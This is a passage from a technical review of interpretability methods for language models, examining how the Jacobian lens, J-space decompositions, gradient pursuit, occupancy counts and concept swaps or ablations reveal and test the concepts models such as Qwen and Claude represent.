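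The rebuilt templates also did poorly at swapping concepts. They moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out of it in at most 9.8% of trials on any model, compared with 15.7% to 59.4% for Concept Lens. Gurnee and colleagues' good results with template swaps on Claude may therefore depend on the model or the details of the procedure.

### Qwen's tokens for whole phrases

Researchers can use the Chinese phrase tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B to look for phrase-like concepts without building new vectors. Nanda and two collaborators first saw these tokens in J-lens readouts at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The line reads like prose until the break suggests a poem or song, and "song" or "poem" appeared in the readouts shortly afterwards. When the three researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrase tokens appeared much less often and the genre appeared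 earlier.

The tokens also appeared on gibberish, and less often on Wikipedia articles. They were fairly common in ordinary chat data, but the researchers had not yet checked whether those sentences were ambiguous.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers subtracted them from its states, a technique called negative steering. They used two prompts for each of three tasks: recognizing a pun, continuing a rhyme, and responding to a hint about wordplay. When given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model explained the pun, but with negative steering it listed the health benefits of eggs. The researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt and had a language model judge whether each one recognized the context. Recognition fell more when they subtracted the phrase directions than in their comparison runs.

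The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose prompts where the tokens were prominent and selected the published responses as illustrations. For each prompt and direction, they used the strongest steering that left the model coherent. Steering that strong could still have damaged the model's ability to understand jokes in general. Steering at any single position alone did not work, and ablating the directions had little effect. Nanda expects ablation with a J-lens vector to remove only part of a concept, because the vector only approximates the model's own direction. Subtracting more of the vector can compensate, but also adds more of its error. Even if the directions do affect the model, they may represent confusion rather than a decision to work out the meaning.

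Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar concepts, but comparing one with Qwen would not settle the question, because the models differ in much more than their vocabularies. A phrase-level lens could help. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries and a version with 557 more, and its example phrases include "what this means". Researchers could check whether that English template responds on the same sentences as the Chinese tokens. If it does, they could build the same template for a model that lacks those tokens.

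### Reading image patches with words in context

Models that accept images provide another test, since parts of an image have no tokens of their own. An image encoder converts each patch into a vector, and a small network maps that vector into the language model's input space. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether the resulting states resemble those the language model produces for words.

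LatentLens runs 2.99 million image captions through each language model and stores the model's states for every token at eight layers. To read an image patch, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch and returns the matching words with their captions. For a patch showing a building, one match was "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context shows that the word means floors.

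GPT-5 counted an image state as interpretable if at least one of the top five words described the patch, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image states were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with a lens that compares states with the model's input vectors, and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5 agreed substantially with human raters on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

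The sentences cannot explain the gap, because the judge saw only the matched words. LatentLens did have the advantage of showing complete words, while the other lenses returned single tokens. But it also compares states with other intermediate states instead of the model's input or output vectors, and this may matter more. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained for the study, fewer than 25% of image states were interpretable with the logit lens at early layers. In those based on the language model OLMo, 60% to 80% were interpretable at layers 24 and 30. The logit lens uses the same vocabulary at every layer, so something other than vocabulary must explain its poor results at early layers, such as the change in coordinates.

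Some matches probably also occur by chance, because the captions mention many common objects and the judge accepted words that described any part of the image. Judging the same words against a randomly chosen image would show how much of the 68% is due to chance.

### When a missing concept is informative

For a lens with a fixed vocabulary, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* separates the two ways of missing a concept:

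share of concepts shown = share in the vocabulary × share of those that reach the top ten

The researchers gave their template lens 38,400 entries, about three times as many as Gurnee and colleagues used, but these covered only 25.7% of the concepts in the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, 77.4% of the covered concepts reached the top ten, so the lens showed 19.9% of all the concepts tested. It had no entry for the other 74.3% of the concepts, which made up about 93% of its misses, so those misses are not evidence about the model. On the other four models, missing entries caused 94% to 97% of the misses. These proportions apply to a test made up entirely of multi-token concepts, and a concept counted as covered only if its exact name was in the vocabulary.

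If a concept has no entry in the lens's vocabulary, its absence from a readout is not evidence about whether the state carries it. If the concept has an entry, the strength of the evidence depends on how the lens performs on known cases. Suppose a lens shows "blackmail" on 80% of the states that carry the concept and 5% of those that do not, and a researcher starts out thinking that a state is equally likely to carry the concept or not. If the word is missing, the chance that the state carries the concept falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. With a weak template that shows the word on 10% of the states that carry the concept and 5% of the others, the chance falls only to about 49%.

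A lens can also miss a concept in its vocabulary if its transport map fails. *What one activation says about a silent bug* includes a program that subtracts orders from stock until the total reaches −2, with no minus sign in the code to reveal that the result is negative. At the end of the file, the logit lens's top ten included "Negative", while the J-lens showed only whitespace and end-of-text tokens. Both lenses read the same state with the same vocabulary, so the word's absence from the J-lens output is not evidence that the vocabulary or the model lacked the concept.

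It is harder to show that a state contains something no lens reveals. In another example from the same study, a program reports a battery charge of 104%. Qwen gave the correct result all five times it was asked what the program would print, and it explained the error every time it was asked whether anything was wrong. None of the decoder's ten readings showed a value above 100, which the study treats as proof that the decoder failed. But the questions may have prompted Qwen to do a calculation it had not done while reading the file. A probe trained to detect out-of-range results in states from unprompted reading would help distinguish these explanations.

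The vocabulary also affects claims about what lies outside J-space. Gurnee and colleagues measure how far a state is from J-space by its distance to the closest combination of at most k lens vectors. Adding vectors for phrases allows more combinations, so the distance can only shrink or stay the same. A concept that appears to lie outside J-space may therefore just be missing from the vocabulary.

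## What the sparsity limit adds and removes

Even without phrases, a lens's vocabulary is large enough to describe almost any state. A J-lens for the largest GPT-2 would have 50,257 lens vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions. If 1,600 of them point in independent directions, adding and subtracting multiples of those alone can produce every possible state, including random noise. Including the remaining vectors gives infinitely many other ways to produce the same state, so a researcher can't tell from such a description which concepts the model is using.

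Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of states that at most k lens vectors can reproduce exactly, using only nonnegative coefficients. By Carathéodory's theorem, any nonnegative combination of vectors in 1,600 dimensions equals one that uses at most 1,600 of them, so setting k to 1,600 would have the same effect as setting no limit.

### A union of cones

The nonnegative multiples of one lens vector form a ray from the origin. Nonnegative combinations of two vectors fill the flat wedge between their rays, and those of k independent vectors fill a k-dimensional cone. J-space is the union of these cones, one for every choice of k vectors.

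Because of this shape, no single matrix can project states onto J-space the way one can for an ordinary subspace. Adding two states that each need k vectors can give a state that needs 2k, which may lie outside J-space. Researchers instead split a state by looking for the nearest point in J-space. That point is the state's J-space component, and the remainder is the state minus that point.

A two-dimensional example shows how the result depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the lens vectors for "ice", "cream" and "ice cream" are v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (0, 1) and v3 = (0.6, 0.8). The state is h = (1.2, 1.6), whose squared length is 4.

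| Vocabulary | k | Nearest point in J-space | Share of squared length explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ice", "cream", "ice cream" | 1 | 2 × v3 | 100% |
| "ice", "cream" | 1 | 1.6 × v2 | 64% |
| "ice", "cream" | 2 | 1.2 × v1 + 1.6 × v2 | 100% |

The state is the same in every row. One concept reproduces it if the vocabulary includes v3. Otherwise it takes two, and a researcher who allows only one will find 36% of the state outside J-space. The number of active concepts and the share of a state inside J-space therefore depend on the vocabulary and the sparsity limit as well as on the model.

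With a real vocabulary, one concept can also be counted twice because it has two tokens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asked Qwen3.6-27B about the currency of a "boot-shaped country". They found the English token "Italy" active at 344 combinations of layer and position, and the Chinese token for Italy at 102.

### How gradient pursuit chooses the vectors

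With GPT-2's vocabulary and k = 25, there are about 10^92 possible sets of vectors, far too many to check. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, which builds up one set step by step. In its nonnegative form, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the whole state as the remainder.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every lens vector, and select the vector with the largest.
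3. Adjust the coefficients of all the selected vectors to reduce the error, keeping them at zero or above.
4. Subtract the new combination from the state to get a new remainder, and return to step 2 until k vectors have been selected.

On the first pass, step 2 is the same calculation as an ordinary readout, so both methods give the same top token if they use the same vectors. They differ from the second token onward, because the pursuit scores tokens only against the remainder left by earlier choices. In the example, the inner products are 2.0 for "ice cream", 1.6 for "cream" and 1.2 for "ice", so all three appear in the readout. Gradient pursuit selects only "ice cream", because that leaves a remainder of zero.

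This removes redundant words, but it can remove a correct description too. Suppose the model represents ice and cream as separate ingredients, so that the state is v1 + v2 = (1, 1). The inner products are 1 for "ice", 1 for "cream" and 1.4 for "ice cream". The pursuit selects "ice cream" first and then "ice", ending with 1.25 × v3 + 0.25 × v1. Like v1 + v2, this reproduces the state exactly with two vectors. However, the inventory no longer includes "cream".

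Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique and that the pursuit can first select a close but wrong vector when a concept is still forming. When they decomposed Sonnet 4.5's states on the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the vectors they grouped under the intermediate result 21 included "twent", "26" and "29".

The lengths of the lens vectors also affect which ones the pursuit selects. If v2 were (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), its inner product with h would be 3.2, and the pursuit would select it ahead of v3, even though v3 points exactly along h. Rescaling every vector to length 1 prevents this. Wang and Reid do so in their own version, which they had to write because the original study released no code for this step. Two studies that both report using gradient pursuit could get different inventories from the same state if only one rescaled the vectors.

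Even a well-chosen token may be a loose label. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* breaks the averaged Jacobian into independent channels, each of which carries one direction in the intermediate state to one direction in the late state. The lens vector for a token is then a mixture:

lens vector = sum over channels of (strength of the channel) × (its match with the token's output row) × (its direction in the intermediate state)

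Tokens that match the same strong channels get similar lens vectors, so when the pursuit selects one of them, it may identify the shared channels more reliably than the particular word.

The ban on negative coefficients also hides what a direction points away from. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the direction in Qwen3-32B from states in which the model plays a role to states in which it acts as its usual assistant self. They extracted this direction separately in 31 languages. Gradient pursuit selected "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the languages. Ranking by inner product put nouns related to assistance at the top and mostly Chinese literary terms at the bottom. The terms at the bottom show what the direction points away from. To recover this content with gradient pursuit, a researcher would have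 to reverse the direction and run the pursuit again.

### Counting the active vectors

Gradient pursuit always selects as many vectors as a researcher requests, even from noise, so finding 25 means little by itself. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. They define occupancy as the number of vectors at which one more lens vector improves the fit less than one more random direction does. If the 26th lens vector explained another 0.2% of the state and the 26th random direction another 0.3%, the occupancy would be about 25.

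In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau in the workspace layers, with a median of about 25 that varies between contexts. Gurnee and colleagues caution that occupancy counts vectors, not ideas, since several vectors can together represent one broader concept.

The researchers don't fix k in advance here, so the figure of 25 isn't simply a limit they chose, but it does depend on the random control. It could be too low because lens vectors come in clusters, such as "spider", "spiders" and "Spider", while random directions are spread evenly. Once the pursuit has used one vector from each relevant cluster, the rest add little, and the random set can overtake the lens vectors even if the state contains more concepts that the vocabulary expresses badly. The figure could also be too high. The model's states vary much more along some directions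 than others, and lens vectors that happen to lie along those directions would beat random ones even if they didn't correspond to anything the model represents.

A stricter control would apply the same random rotation to all the lens vectors, which preserves their clusters but breaks their connection to the state. Gurnee and colleagues use a rotated set in their study of attention heads, but they describe their occupancy control only as random directions.

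The near-zero occupancy in early layers has a similar weakness. The lens vectors there occupy a small part of the residual stream, so they can't reproduce much of a state that extends beyond it, whatever the state contains. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold nothing the model could verbalize or hold verbalizable content that the lens fails to read.

Wang and Reid add a minimum strength, counting a token as active only if the pursuit selects it among the first 25 and its coefficient exceeds 5% of the state's length. For a question about what the largest land animal eats, they tracked related words that Qwen3.6-27B never wrote, such as "mammal" and "vegetation". None counted as active below layer 20. The minimum strength caused this, not the choice of vectors, so a researcher who only listed the selected tokens would have missed the change with depth.

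Wang and Reid also found that k can affect comparisons between layers. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times, the middle layers of each pass had more active tokens per layer than the others, but this pattern weakened when they raised k to 50. The choice of method mattered too. Gradient pursuit and a list of the eight highest-ranked tokens gave substantially different words, and two findings based on the ranked list did not hold when they repeated the measurement with gradient pursuit.

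### How much of a state J-space explains

A small set of random directions can explain several percent of any state's squared length if there are enough directions to choose from. Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary has 248,320 vectors in 5,120 dimensions. With that many random directions, a short calculation suggests that the best one would explain about 0.4% of the squared length, the best 16 roughly 5%, and the best 25 between 7% and 8%.

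Gurnee and colleagues subtract this kind of chance fit. With k set to each workspace layer's median occupancy, the lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random control did. Elsewhere they say the J-space component is never more than 10% of the variance, without mentioning the subtraction. These statements are not equivalent. If the lens vectors explained 15% of the variance and the random directions 8%, the excess would be 7 points but the component would be 15%.

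They report some other figures without a random control. In concept vectors they built by averaging the model's states, the J-space component at k = 16 carried a median of 6–7% of the variance. In similar vectors built from prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, the share at k = 25 was roughly 10–15%. These shares can only grow as k increases, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Neither share is far above what chance would give in a model of Qwen's size, though the chance level for Claude depends on dimensions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The shares alone therefore can't establish that the component is special. The evidence for that comes from experiments that edit the component and the remainder separately.

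Requiring nonnegative coefficients lowers the share, because allowing negative ones could only improve the fit. Allowing them would also improve the fit of the random directions, so the effect on the excess is hard to predict.

The share is also a poor measure of how many concepts J-space can hold. If every lens vector's contribution to a state shrank to a tenth, J-space's share of the variance would fall about a hundredfold, but the state would still contain the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless cite the small share when they argue that J-space has limited capacity in the sense of global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes only a few contents available to all its processes at a time.

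### Reading lists of 80 words

To test capacity more directly, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any workspace layer.

| List | Words present at a comma, all workspace layers | At layer 79 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | About six of those read so far | One or two |
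| Words from one category | Nearly all 80, including words not yet read | Fewer |

When the words in the list were unrelated, the count stayed flat as the list grew, and only the most recent few remained. When they all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words. After the model had read only "shark", its readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

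Words the model hasn't read can't be memories of the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model focuses on the shared category, which the lens displays as many individual animals. A state that pointed only toward "animal" could produce much the same readout, since the lens vectors for animals probably all lie near that direction. Gradient pursuit removes this kind of redundancy, but the list experiment uses ordinary rankings, so k and the ban on negative coefficients don't affect it.

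The top-25 threshold means one layer can show at most 25 of the 80 words, so a count near 80 is possible only because the researchers combined layers. Together, the 14 workspace layers they sampled can show up to 350 words. Combining layers also raises the count for unrelated words, from one or two to about six. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model increases its capacity by storing different concepts at different layers, though some of the increase could come from words that reach the top 25 at some layer by chance.

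Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare these numbers with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They suspect the occupancy of 25 is too high because it counts output tokens, and several tokens may describe different aspects of one object or scene. They prefer the list results as a guide, which gave one or two coherent ideas per layer and around six in total.

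### Whether the method builds in the limit

Some of J-space's limited capacity follows from its definition, which allows only k vectors at a time. A ranked list of 25 words also has a fixed capacity, which makes concepts appear to compete. When Gurnee and colleagues followed eight animals with a series of colors, color words dominated the readout after a single color. But if 20 color words enter the top 25, 20 other words must leave, even if their inner products with the state haven't changed.

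Several results are harder to explain this way. The number of unrelated words, about six, or one or two at a single layer, is far below what the threshold allows. Nearly all the words in a category can pass the same threshold, so the difference between the lists must come from the model's states or from how the lens vectors are arranged. The main pattern held when Gurnee and colleagues varied the threshold and compared the list words with control words that never appeared in the prompt.

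A further experiment gave the model two things to think about while it copied an unrelated sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they often appeared in the top ten at the same token. If one was present, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. When one was a concept and the other an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, against 29% in the control. A shortage of places in the list would affect both pairs, so it doesn't easily explain why only the pair with arithmetic fell far below its control. Adding the concept moderately reduced how often the answer to the problem appeared somewhere in the response, from 95% of trials with only the arithmetic to 72%.

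These results support a real limit on how much the model represents at once, but they don't establish a particular number. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory but is not convinced by every detail of the paper's account of its structure. He expects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't carry over to other models.

### Comparing two candidate spaces

Since J-space changes with the vocabulary and the way researchers fit the lens, Gurnee and colleagues propose a distance between two versions of it. For a space F, let d_F(x) be the distance from a state x to the nearest point in F. The distance between F and G is then

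square root of the mean over states x of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²

where the states come from the model's activity on real text. A one-sided version counts only the states that G fits worse than F does. If it is zero, G fits every sampled state at least as well as F, and F is in effect contained in G.

In the earlier example with k = 1, suppose F uses only "ice" and "cream", and G also includes "ice cream". For the single state h, d_F is 1.2 and d_G is 0, so the distance is 1.2. The one-sided distance is 0 from F to G and 1.2 from G to F, as expected when G has the larger vocabulary. Researchers could use these distances to check whether adding phrases eventually stops changing J-space, or whether a lens built from ten texts gives nearly the same space as one built from a thousand.

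The distance between two spaces compares only how well they fit the sampled states. Suppose F has only "ice", G has only "cream", and every sampled state is (1, 1). Each state is a distance of 1 from both spaces, so the distance between the spaces is zero and each counts as contained in the other, even though F would represent the states with "ice" and G with "cream". A small distance between lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts would therefore not show that they identify the same concepts.

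The definition of J-space is also inconsistent, because the text requires nonnegative combinations while the formula uses linear spans, which allow negative coefficients. For the state (−1, 0), which points directly away from "ice", the formula with k = 1 gives a distance of zero, placing the state entirely inside J-space, because −1 × v1 reproduces it exactly. Under the definition in the text, the nearest point is the origin, so the distance is 1 and the state has no J-space component. Gurnee and colleagues list positive coefficients among possible refinements of the formula, although their gradient pursuit already requires nonnegative ones. The distance describes the same J-space as their measurements only if it is also computed with nonnegative coefficients.

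## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the lens finds

A component that explains only a few percent of a state's variance could still contain most of what the model uses. To test this, researchers change the state along lens vectors while the model processes a prompt, then check whether the output changes as it should if the concept plays its supposed role. Nearly all such experiments on Claude models come from Gurnee and colleagues.

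### Editing a state along lens vectors

The experiments use four kinds of edit. Here h is the state and v is a lens vector.

| Edit | New state | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | Strengthens a concept, or weakens it if α is negative |
| Ablation | h − (h · v / v · v) v | Removes the state's component along v |
| Lens-coordinate swap | h + V(σ(c) − c) | Exchanges one concept for another |
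| Clamping | h with chosen coordinates reset to their values in an unedited run | Stops later layers from rebuilding a concept |

In the swap, the two columns of V are the lens vectors for the source and target tokens. The coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, give the amount of each vector in the state h, and σ exchanges the two amounts.

Suppose the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (5.6, 0.8, 7). The state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", plus a third entry that belongs to neither. Its inner product with "ant" is 4 because the two vectors overlap, so the 5 units of "spider" add 3 to the 1 unit of "ant". The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap. After the swap, the state contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and equals (4, 4, 7).

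How much a swap changes a state depends on the difference between the amounts of the two concepts in it. If the state contains equally little of both, the swap does nothing, so a failed swap may only mean that the source concept's lens vector was barely active.

Attention can also copy the original concept back from an unedited position, so Gurnee and colleagues usually apply a swap at every token position and across a band of layers.

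### Swapping an intermediate step

On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". The swap affected a step that the model had computed on its own.

A swap can also change what the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the model had also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

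Another prompt gave the model a series of past choices between A and B, the last of which was A. In one version the last outcome had made the model happy, and in the other it had made the model sad. Both versions included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the prompt's final full stop, the readout showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these strategies between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing, because a model that was only predicting the next token would not need to represent a strategy at that full stop.

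Gurnee and colleagues tested how often such swaps work on 50 two-hop factual prompts, replacing the true intermediate concept with another chosen at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors on all three models. Ablating the intermediate concept's J-lens vector on multihop prompts also changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence. The swaps are better evidence that the J-lens finds the directions the model uses, because a successful swap has to produce one particular answer, while general damage to the output also raises KL divergence.

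### Whether the swap changes the step or the answer

The spider swap would be less interesting if the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector and the "ant" vector some of the "6" vector. The edit could then change the answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing when each swap takes effect. If the "spider" vector contained some of "8", a state carrying "spider" would also have a raised coordinate on "8", and swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same layers as swapping "spider". They applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Among successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer.

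Nanda considers a related explanation for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could identify something French and the need for a capital in parallel, then add the two without any intermediate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda takes the timing result as evidence against this explanation in Claude, although the two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts in Qwen.

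A weakness of the timing test is that an answer swap could also fail at earlier layers because the lens vectors for the answers are less accurate there. Some of the answers are numbers, and number words do poorly in another swap experiment.

A swap might also just make the model more likely to output the inserted word. That can't easily explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" produces "6", and the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is a stricter test. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each of two intermediate results with the same number, 63. They also replaced "doubled", which their analysis had identified as the model's representation of multiplying by 2.

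| Swap | Calculation it implies | Answer that became most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The later layers must have applied the remaining operations to the inserted number, because an edit that only made "63" a more likely output would not give 70 in one case and 133 in another.

An ablation experiment also counts against this explanation. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector at late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it at early workspace layers left the model largely able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely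 to say "France" when asked for a different country.

If the early vector only promoted the word, removing it should have made "France" less likely. The model apparently needs the vector to identify what to avoid. The model had originally succeeded at both tasks on all 63 items, so some decline would be expected by chance. However, an equally large edit along the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

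Word-pushing is harder to rule out in long responses. Nanda points out that whether the model says a particular word early can affect everything it writes afterwards.

### One swap, many questions

If several parts of the model read the same "France" direction, swapping it for another country's direction should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time.

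A further test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The answer implied by the swap became the top output in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

The average combines categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of 48 with number words, and 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, where months did better. In most failed trials the model still gave the original answer, but the implied answer often appeared further down the list. This suggests that the edit moved the state in the right direction but not far enough.

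Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present before the edit. The researchers measured this presence as the cosine similarity between the state and the concept's lens vector, which they call workspace loading. Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula, since a weakly active source vector leaves little to exchange, so the relationship doesn't show that the model uses concepts with low loading less.

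Gurnee and colleagues offer two interpretations of the failures with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for the number tokens. In the arithmetic problem, swapping the vectors for 21 or 42 worked, but swapping those for 4 or 17, which appear in the prompt, had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial effect.

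Building a vector for each number without the lens could help separate the two interpretations. If swapping the whole vector worked but swapping its J-space component didn't, the model would be using something outside the J-space that the lens defines. Adding better number vectors to the lens would then show whether the vocabulary was the problem.

### Splitting a concept into two parts

The researchers wanted to test whether J-space is special or whether other directions carrying the same concept work just as well. For this they needed concept vectors that could lie partly outside J-space, and J-lens vectors lie entirely inside it by definition. The researchers therefore built concept vectors from the model's states and used gradient pursuit to split each one into a J-space component and a remainder.

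For verbal reports, the researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered a "Tell me about [concept]" prompt, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. For two-hop reasoning, they averaged states over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. Varying the clues and questions helps cancel out the effect of each prompt's wording. They then subtracted the average over all intermediate concepts.

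In the report experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made it report rugby. A swap counted as a success if the replacement reached the top five outputs. In the two-hop experiment, which used 90 prompts, the implied answer had to be the top output.

| Swap | Verbal report | Two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
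| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component did much better than the remainder in both experiments, although it made up only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors used for reports and about 10–15% for two-hop reasoning. The remainder can affect later layers, which may then write the concept back into J-space. Clamping blocks this route by holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. With clamping, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that most of its effect on reasoning passes through J-space.

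The 5% and 59% figures for reports come from edits of equal size. In the original concept vectors, the J-space component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equalizing their lengths makes it nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder. The comparison shows which part has more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes when the model runs normally. The remainder may also include features that tend to accompany a concept without representing it, which would dilute the remainder's effect. Lens vectors might also have a built-in advantage, since the method chooses directions for their effect on the output.

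The clamping result is more informative for reasoning than for reports. Near the output, a token's lens vector is almost the same as the unembedding row the model uses to score that token, so holding the "rugby" coordinate fixed there would make it hard for the model to say "rugby", however the concept had reached that point. This is less of a concern in the two-hop experiment, where the researchers clamped the intermediate concept and the model had to output a different word. Even then, clamping keeps the original concept active in J-space, so the result mainly shows whether the model's answer follows J-space or the rest of the activation when the two disagree.

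Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model could report injected concepts. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, added a concept's lens vector to the states on the user's turn, and asked what it detected. The model named the concept in most trials. After they injected "lightning", it named lightning when asked, but the word did not appear earlier in its response.

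The J-space component of a concept vector produced reports nearly as often as the lens vector did. The rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none with clamping. The reports depended on a small set of attention heads that relay lens vectors between positions. Disabling the 1% of workspace-layer heads that do the most relaying reduced the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. Disabling the relay heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

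Viswanath ran a similar injection experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reports that the remainder has effects the model denies. Injecting it raised the log probability of the concept's token by up to 21 nats, but the model never named the concept when asked. A natural language autoencoder, which translates a state into text, identified the concept nearly every time. When Viswanath combined the remainder of one concept with the J-space component of another, the model named only the second concept.

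This supports the finding that models mostly report what is in J-space, but it also shows that the remainder can affect the output. An increase of 21 nats multiplies a probability by about a billion. A token that started at one in a trillion would rise to only about one in a thousand, so a large increase need not change what the model says. The result also depends on how many Jacobian directions count as J-space. Viswanath found that reporting changed smoothly with this number. If enough directions are counted, the remainder will contain too little of the concept for the model to report.

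### Tasks that do not follow the swap

If J-space serves only some kinds of processing, a swap should change some uses of a fact and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight prose passages whose language was clear but never named, and swapped the language in J-space while the model read the question. For a Spanish passage, they swapped Spanish for French.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
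|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap in almost every trial, but the swap had little effect on how it continued the text or whether it detected the foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so the readouts alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

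However, the researchers edited the model's states only at the question tokens, so the model could still attend to the unedited states of the Spanish text when it continued the passage. The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the J-space representation of Spanish at the question tokens, but the model might still use the J-space representation in the passage.

An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the researchers edited every position. They showed the model passages with line breaks at a regular width and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model then answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of the length, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the passage, it still broke the line in the same place. This pattern held across 11 passages.

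Here the lack of an effect on continuation is less surprising, because the readouts contained almost no numbers to swap during that task. The model's correct line breaks are more informative. Without those numbers in J-space, it must have represented the length in some other form, and the question apparently led it to put the number into J-space as well.

### Removing the strongest lens vectors

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which tasks depend on J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not just stop it from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

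Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed predictions much less at most positions. The predictions it did disrupt often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The researchers also compared fourteen tasks:

| Result of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
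|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | MMLU multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Performance well below that of unablated Haiku 4.5 | Decoding Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-hop reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its steps | GSM8K math problems, answered directly or with written reasoning |

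Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. Writing out steps may help the model with math because it can store intermediate results in its text instead of in J-space.

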